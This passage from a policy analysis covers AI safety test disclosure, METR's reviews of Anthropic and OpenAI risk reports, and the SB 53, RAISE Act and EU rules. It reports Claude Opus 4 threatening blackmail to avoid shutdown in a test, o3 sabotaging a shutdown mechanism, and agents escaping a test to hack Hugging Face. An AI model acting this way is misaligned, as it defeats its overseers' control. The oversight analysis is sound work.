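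The argument that compulsory publication reduces testing depends on four conditions. The company must be free not to test. The authorities must be able to discover what the company knows, or the company could test and hide the result as before. Outsiders must judge a company less harshly for having no result than for having a bad one. And the test must be worth little to the company apart from its effect on outsiders.

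That last condition is the doubtful one for AI. A company needs to know what its model can do to train it, sell it and choose safeguards for it, and most large developers have publicly promised to run certain tests. A duty to publish probably wouldn't stop them from running a standard biology test. But it could well discourage tests that nobody expects, such as an expensive attempt to draw out a hidden ability, or a month spent following up one strange transcript. A company is most likely to learn something new from such work, but a manager can decline to fund it without breaking any promise.

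The theory also understates what society loses when companies test less. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers don't benefit from a bad result that stays secret. But an AI company's engineers can fix a fault they find even if nobody outside the company hears of it.

### Making the test compulsory too

A government could respond by requiring the tests as well as their publication. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control what companies investigate, a duty to publish would not reduce testing. Los Angeles County came close to this with restaurants, which can't avoid a bad hygiene grade by choosing not to examine their own kitchens. According to Dranove and Jin, hospital admissions for food-borne disease fell by 20 percent after the county made restaurants display their grades in 1998.

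But regulators usually know less than companies do about what to look for. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not have to test whether the brake cables lasted. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to check whether the smoke was poisonous.

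A rule that required "a virology test" would leave much larger gaps. A company could comply by asking each question once, even if the model refused most of them, whereas a determined team might spend weeks finding out what the model knew. The company could also choose a test that reveals as little as possible. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose what information to produce, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A company that tests only whether its model is below a danger threshold has only that result to publish. They also find that a higher standard for passing can make the tests more informative.

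Compulsory tests can also draw effort away from other work. After the American government began publishing some of the quality measures it collected on nursing homes, the homes showed no significant improvement on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones, according to one study that Dranove and Jin describe. An AI company has a limited number of good testers, and a long list of required tests would take up their time first.

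### The blackmail test

*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the best-known case of an AI company suffering for its openness, Anthropic's blackmail test of May 2025. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails, which revealed that a newer system was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. Anthropic had designed the scenario to force the model to choose between accepting the shutdown and manipulating somebody.

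Anthropic also faced a backlash on social media over another test, in which the model reported "unethical" use to the authorities. Some people thought the results would make users distrust both the model and the company. Rivals that published less avoided this sort of attention, but their models weren't necessarily better behaved. Within days, an outside group, Palisade Research, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

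Many real readers seem to have thought worse of the company that published its results, whereas Grossman's buyers would have assumed the worst about the companies that kept quiet. Another company that saw this reaction could reasonably conclude that inventing unusual test scenarios is a poor use of its time, or that it should at least keep the results to itself.

There is little evidence, though, that any company has tested less for this reason. Google's late card and OpenAI's missing one came in March and April of that year, so the reaction to the blackmail test can't explain them. Anthropic has kept publishing embarrassing findings, including the failure of its contractor filters. Smith notes that managers in general disclose bad news more often than these theories can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company and told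 Goldman that it wanted to pressure other developers, so it probably gains more from frankness than a rival would.

A similar fear affects outside investigators. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about a hacking incident at OpenAI, METR wrote that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This influenced its judgements about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI had no duty to invite METR and could decline next time. METR's admission shows that the worry alone can affect a public report, though it doesn't establish that any developer has been put off.

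### What a test result is worth in court

Lawsuits give companies another motive for silence. Polinsky and Shavell cite cases over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco that involved the threat of liability for hiding risks. A company's own documents can be very damaging in such a case. A lawyer might therefore advise a client either to publish promptly, so that nobody can accuse it of concealment, or not to create the documents.

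Suppose somebody uses the invented company's model to make a weapon. If the company had measured the 55 percent score, the victims' lawyers would argue that it knew the danger, and they wouldn't need a court order to get the score if it had been published. If the company had never run the test, they would have to argue that a careful company would have done so. That is hard to prove when nobody else runs such tests but much easier when every rival does, so fear of lawsuits may encourage testing as it becomes normal in the industry.

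The type of liability matters too. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. Polinsky and Shavell find that this leaves the problem unchanged, because in their model companies take the required care and then owe nothing. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then know that they will be compensated and do not need the test results, while the company wants to know the risk so that it can set the right price, so it no longer matters whether disclosure is compulsory.

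This solution works poorly for the worst AI risks. An engineered epidemic could cause damage worth more than everything the company owns. If paying a hundredth of the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to measure the rest.

### How well the theory fits AI companies

Smith suggests that costs are the likelier explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information, and that Dye's theory is likelier when outsiders can't be sure they do. By that standard, costs explain why a large developer leaves out its biology score, since it has usually promised to run such tests. Dye's theory better fits new kinds of misbehaviour and models used only inside a company, because outsiders don't know what the company has looked for.

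Grossman's assumptions about buyers fit AI customers badly. His buyers pay less for a worse box of apples, but someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets loses nothing if the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, at least until the stranger succeeds. That customer therefore has little reason to notice a missing test result or pay less because of it. Wan and colleagues ranked five of the largest developers in the middle of their transparency index, and suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

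The result of a dangerous-ability test can be bad news to one audience and good news to another. If a model outscores virologists, the result will worry a security official but appeal to a drug company, so the developer may be quite happy to publish it. Evidence that a model deceives its users has no such appeal, so a company has more reason to hide it.

Grossman's seller also knows exactly how many apples are in the box, and the buyer can count them after the sale. AI companies, however, are often unsure what their models can do, and their customers cannot repeat most of the tests. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company can prove its results to the public, for example by having a reputable independent body vouch for them.

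## Can outside reviewers see the confidential material and vouch for it?

Some outside reviewers see the confidential material. A company gives an independent organisation the full version of a risk report. The organisation judges the argument, checks what the company removed from the public version, and publishes its opinion without revealing the confidential details. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they learn whether it convinced a reviewer who saw it. METR has published several such reviews since October 2025, most of them about Anthropic.

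The invented company from earlier has a gap in its public risk report labelled "intellectual property". In the full version, that passage explains that a fault in the conversation-routing system switched off the biology filter for three weeks. A reviewer with both versions could write that one gap conceals a failed safeguard, that the label is accurate but incomplete, and that the passage raised the reviewer's estimate of the risk. The reviewer could not mention the routing system, but few readers would need to know about it.

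The same reviewer would probably not discover that the filter had actually failed for five weeks, because only four engineers know and the full report contains the same mistake. A reviewer who reads documents can judge whether a conclusion follows from the facts a company has written down. To check those facts, the reviewer has to question staff, search records or test the systems.

### Anthropic's rules

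Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of its risk reports, but calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Its policy requires a full review only for "significantly redacted" reports on "highly capable" models.

A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers counts as highly capable only if it could do so at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The alternative criterion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which requires a rate double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to still faster progress. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if the effective computing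 power behind models normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

Anthropic itself judges whether a report meets these conditions, and data on how fast it is advancing are among the things it guards most closely. The rule also doesn't cover heavily redacted reports on models below the threshold. Readers can't judge such a report for themselves, and no one else has to review it unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for this. When Mowshowitz wrote about the August 2026 report, the trust had not asked for a review of it. But Anthropic has arranged several reviews that its policy apparently didn't require.

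Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and they need reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them there may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not have a family member, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the trust's approval.

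The reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive has approved the report by then, so a critical review can correct the public record but comes too late to affect the approval. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

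The reviewer assesses the redactions as well as the report's evidence and reasoning. It describes the general scope of the redactions, says whether it accepts the stated reasons for them, and judges whether they balance the company's interests fairly against the public's. It also reports whether any redaction matters to its disagreements with the company. This is probably the most useful part for readers, who can then see whether the missing text might explain those disagreements.

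Anthropic's policy bars reviewers from disclosing confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. The company promises not to restrict them otherwise, even if they criticise how it behaved during the review. This written promise is an advance, since none of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored in December 2025 had promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. But the policy gives only examples of confidential information. If Anthropic can decide what else counts, it still has some control over what reviewers write.

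### METR's reviews, October 2025 to May 2026

METR's first review of this kind covered Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its work or anyone else's. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the draft, the proposed redactions and the replacement text. The team also received a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and samples of data from tests of the models' behaviour, and could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel.

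METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to compare the two accounts. This is a good way to catch a false answer, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

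METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its risk report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning to look good. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others. The review therefore also benefited people who read only the risk report.

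METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low and found the redactions justified on balance. Its main disagreement was that it thought Opus 4 might be able to hide simple misaligned goals without writing them down in its reasoning. METR also could not verify the estimate of effective compute that mattered to its conclusion, so it relied on Anthropic's word for that. Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication but made no changes. METR wrote that the process had not altered its conclusions or tone.

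Five days earlier, METR (2025) published a narrower review of how OpenAI had tested whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to make it dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines determined which ones were in scope, and OpenAI had to approve the published post.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR had access to the unredacted text and other internal materials. It recommends reading its review of the February version, which covers the report as METR first received it. This seems right, since a review of a corrected report doesn't show how good the company's reasoning was before outsiders corrected it.

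METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A model like Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, has no such record of public use.

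METR (2026) reached its harshest verdict in May, concluding that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the claim that the danger of its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the models. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier work by METR had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

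METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but the more important part of METR's verdict is that Anthropic's published argument didn't establish this.

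METR's summaries of these two spring reviews don't mention whether Anthropic could redact them. METR's later reports give that information at the top.

### Four companies in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored them.

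METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report itself. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Any of the companies might have been tempted to veto such an uncomfortable finding.

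METR had some evidence beyond what the companies told it. One of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Later in the year, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A company can't pass this kind of test by writing a good report, because the result depends on whether the attacks succeed.

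The agreements also let the companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and withdraw without any announcement at any time before they approved any of their information for publication. Silent withdrawal could badly distort the results. If six companies joined an assessment and the two with the weakest monitoring left after reading their private reports, the public report would read as if only four had ever joined, and readers would think the industry safer than it is.

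METR probably needed the offer to get four competitors to take part in an untested process. It also disclosed other compromises it made, such as setting a fairly high bar for which redactions to contest, avoiding inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes leaving out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that wasn't very relevant to the assessment. METR gave its need for good relations with the companies as a reason for leaving out such claims. Outsiders can't tell how often that changed the decision, because most careful authors would cut weak claims of little relevance anyway.

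### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited three people to investigate: two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher working for METR on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. In its first private report, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, and OpenAI invited the investigators back to resolve them. METR noted in its second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the investigators again and supplied a fuller set. The three investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, far more than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable.

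OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. It set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have foreseen it or had responded well, the two questions a regulator would probably have started with.

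OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It removed some figures and limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property for both. METR had quoted more than a hundred in its private report, so it paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. It's hard to see how a hundred short excerpts would help a rival much more than thirty. Paraphrases preserve most of the meaning but lose the exact wording, which another researcher would need in order to check whether METR had interpreted an agent correctly.

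OpenAI also gave feedback on other matters, and in response METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In 2025 METR wrote that Anthropic's review had changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. It gave a weaker assurance after the OpenAI investigation, writing only that it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

OpenAI also published its own report on the incident, which drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report in advance or check its claims. A reader who knew METR had investigated could easily assume it had also vouched for OpenAI's report.

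### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company presents the access as a way to be publicly accountable for material it can't publish. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

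METR's review of the misalignment section of the August 2026 risk report came out five days later under older and stricter terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Those powers do not fit well with the freedom to publish that Anthropic promises reviewers in its policy, though that promise may apply only to reviews under the policy. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

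The new access produced two reports on 5 November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied internal data over about eleven weeks and let METR interview employees. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press journalists Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that the main reason was AI's own contribution to the research. METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. It warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks that are hard to score, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

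Readers have to take most of this on trust. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that rival developers could use it to speed up their own work. This reason is serious and not only commercial, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research could help every rival do the same, at a time when Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down. But legislators and the public need the same evidence to judge whether he is right about slowing down.

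METR partly made up for the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to synthesize it. A reviewer can vouch for clear evidence fairly easily, but when the evidence is ambiguous, another expert might disagree with the reviewer's interpretation, and readers cannot find out whether one would.

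The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what a reviewer can find by comparing a company's public and private texts. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

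The public wording, "less than two", was consistent with 1.97, but many readers would have imagined a much lower number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Confidentiality can hardly explain the choice, since a rival would learn almost nothing more from "roughly two".

A factor of two also matters in Anthropic's own policy, where one definition of a highly capable model includes a doubling of the rate of progress. Such a model is one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold already.

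The review appeared 83 days after the risk report and nearly four months after the last date the report covered. That is a long delay for a company that may be making two years of progress in one. But METR could hardly have made the same findings much faster, because it needed weeks of data and interviews.

### What a redaction summary statement guarantees

METR now puts a redaction summary statement at the top of its reports, in which it says whether important information is missing.

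| METR's report | What the companies could do | What METR stated |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Redact non-public facts, or withdraw silently | Nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted |
| METR on the OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Redact non-public facts | Nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Veto the review, or redact any part | No redactions |
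| METR on Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Redact non-public facts | Most of the most informative evidence was missing |

The statement makes it harder for a company to remove an important finding unnoticed. Anthropic could take out the evidence on acceleration in November, but its written agreement with METR gave METR the right to tell readers that it had done so. OpenAI's 2025 contract terms make the terms themselves confidential, so a tester bound by them might have needed permission even to mention that OpenAI could redact the tester's report.

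METR vouches only that nothing else important *to its conclusions* is missing, and it decides what is important. In the Frontier Risk Report, it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement and that companies had removed several interesting details without any mention in the text. METR was asking whether agents could start a rogue deployment. Some of those details might have been very important to a security official who wanted to know which company had the weakest monitoring.

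The redaction statement also doesn't cover anything the company never showed the reviewer, or anything the reviewer left out to avoid a quarrel. If OpenAI had excluded a damaging week from the dates of the investigation, METR could still have written truthfully that OpenAI had redacted nothing important. Nor does the statement show whether the company's answers were true. Readers should therefore check the scope and access before the redaction statement.

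### Is METR independent enough?

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to be a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. An accountant who used to live with or date someone under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, but Anthropic's rule for reviewers seems to cover only current relationships.

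Some of the objections are about money. SE Gyges points out that the free use of models METR accepts from AI companies has monetary value. SE Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, where its former chief executive now works. There is no evidence that anyone attached conditions to this money, and SE Gyges concedes that the suspected tacit understanding is impossible to prove.

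The free credits are a smaller worry than access, which gives the companies far more influence over METR. METR used about $400,000 worth of credits in the OpenAI investigation. In August 2026, it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, and less than one percent of that would have paid for the investigation. But METR can't buy access to unreleased models and internal records at any price. A reader who commented on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

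Another fair objection is that outside reviewers have few staff. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The new funding will help, but METR already had to rely on AI agents to read the OpenAI transcripts. If reviewers increasingly use AI models to check AI companies, their conclusions will depend partly on how reliable those models are.

The OpenAI investigation drew a related complaint that OpenAI got good publicity from an independent inquiry while setting its scope and controlling what the investigators could publish. METR acknowledged much of this in its report. It said that worry about discouraging future invitations and the need for strong working relationships with companies both influenced its editing. In its defence, METR says that it stands by its findings, that OpenAI was forthcoming with data, and that the investigation set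 a good precedent. Without the compromises there would probably have been no outside investigation, because OpenAI was free to refuse one.

METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported one conclusion and had publicly understated its acceleration. It published both findings, which a reviewer that only wanted to please its host would not have done. But METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in both of its reviews of sabotage reports and in both of its reviews of sections on automated research. The risk may well have been low each time, but nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and the company disagreed.

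SE Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, but Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it. METR wrote that its pilot with the four companies was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public.

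## What do laws require companies to tell governments and the public?

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, but it must comply with disclosure laws. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a summary of some test results. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the European Union, developers have had to report to officials since August 2025, and officials have been able to fine them since August 2026. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements with companies.

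All of these arrangements let a company tell the public less than it tells officials. They differ in how much the officials get.

### What California makes public

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

These large developers must publish two documents. One is a safety framework, which must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, how it uses outside testers and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The other document is a transparency report, due by the day the company releases a new or substantially modified model. It must summarise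 the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. The company can meet the reporting requirement with a system card that includes this information.

The duty is narrow because the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escapes control. A test showing that a model often lies to its users about small matters would probably fall outside the definition.

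SB 53 also requires only "summaries" and doesn't mention scores, the number of questions or which version of the model a company tested. The invented company could therefore argue that it complies by publishing only the main conclusion of its virus-culture test.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published the 4 percent score and concealed the 55 percent one might break that rule, especially if it implied that the model lacked the knowledge. But the rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the company could argue that it reported the score for the version its customers use.

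### What goes only to the state

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. The California Legislature's analysis lists the removal of that provision among the late amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

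The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic's policy goes further than the law. If Anthropic had followed only SB 53, the state might have received a summary of the model's risks, but the public would have learned nothing from it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

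- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Californians can normally ask to see documents their government holds, but SB 53 exempts the incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests. The legislature's stated reason is that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of how an attack worked, but the exemption covers the whole report, including the incident's date and the company's name, for which the reason is weaker.

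One advantage of a blanket exemption is that companies have less reason to write their reports vaguely if they know journalists can't request them. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether companies do write more clearly as a result, because they can't read the reports.

### One redacted passage

SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes under the law if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

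Suppose the invented company wrote in its draft system card that the biology filter did not run on some conversations for three weeks, and that the cause was a routing system that sent long conversations to an older server. The company wants to remove both facts.

The company first needs a permitted ground for the redaction. The design of the routing system may well be a trade secret. If the older server is still running, public safety is also a ground, because an attacker could deliberately write long messages to avoid the filter. Embarrassment and commercial sensitivity that falls short of a trade secret are not permitted grounds. SB 53 is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which also protects "other confidential business information". The law might therefore not allow a redaction like the one that METR judged commercially sensitive but not intellectual property.

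The redaction must also be necessary. The company may remove the cause, since that protects the routing design, but it should leave in the three weeks, because removing them protects nothing on the list, at least once the company has fixed the fault. It then states in a note that it removed a technical description of an internal system to protect a trade secret, and files the original.

Nobody checks a company's redactions in advance. The company doesn't have to send the unredacted document to the state, and only the Attorney General can sue over an improper redaction.

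The company can also avoid the rule altogether by leaving the filter failure out of the card. SB 53 asks for a summary, so there would be no redaction to explain. The remaining check is the ban on misleading statements. It would be false for the company to claim that the filter had protected every conversation, but much harder to challenge the company if it claimed only that safeguards keep the risk low. If the company honestly but mistakenly reported that the filter had been off for three weeks instead of five, the good-faith exemption would probably protect it.

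### California's first year

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the best-known accusation that a company failed to do so, made by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies. In May 2026, OpenAI published an SB 53 framework in which it committed to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations.

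OpenAI is "confident" that it complies. It published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra at the highest level for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment of loss of control, the danger OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million for three violations. A larger problem is that other companies may learn from the case to make vaguer promises. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that the law only makes companies follow the rules they choose for themselves. OpenAI is open to this accusation because it made a specific promise. A company that had promised to "consider" loss of control "as appropriate" would have almost nothing to violate.

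The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the incident rules. Hundreds of agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems, but SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report it. California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the law's four incident definitions require physical injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused neither. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it.

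From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. If no other incident has met the threshold, the first report could show zero incidents for the year of the attack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It defends the law's overall design, in which companies disclose their practices and evidence and the government gains the means to verify them. So far, though, the law gives officials no right to inspect a company's tests, which limits how much they can verify.

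### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments bring the act close to California's SB 53. She signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

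The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's redaction rule almost word for word, including the duty to keep originals for five years. It also exempts the same kinds of reports from public-records requests. Both states would therefore treat the redacted passage about the biology filter the same way. Their rules differ mostly in what the state can demand.

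| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from when the developer determines, or could reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
| Departing from quarterly reports on internal use | The developer sets another reasonable schedule | The state office has to agree |
| Passing those internal-use reports to other agencies | No express power | Allowed |
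| Adding new publication duties | Needs a change in the law | The office may do it by regulation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

New York's power to add duties by regulation could matter most. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. In principle, it could require companies to publish the number of questions in each biology test, or scores with and without safeguards. California's legislature would have to pass another bill to require the same.

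New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list names, addresses, major owners and people to contact, but it doesn't have to include any test results.

### The European Union

European officials receive far more detail than officials in either American state. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

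The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a full report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The company may not redact this report unless national-security law requires it.

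The report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and describe its evaluations and their results. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the company from choosing the least revealing samples. For the virus-culture test, officials would get both scores, the method and at least five of the questions with the model's answers. This includes some of the information that the invented company withholds from its own directors.

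The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if, and to the extent that, it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could argue that no summary is necessary because the officials already have everything. The exception for sensitive commercial information is also broader than California's protection for trade secrets.

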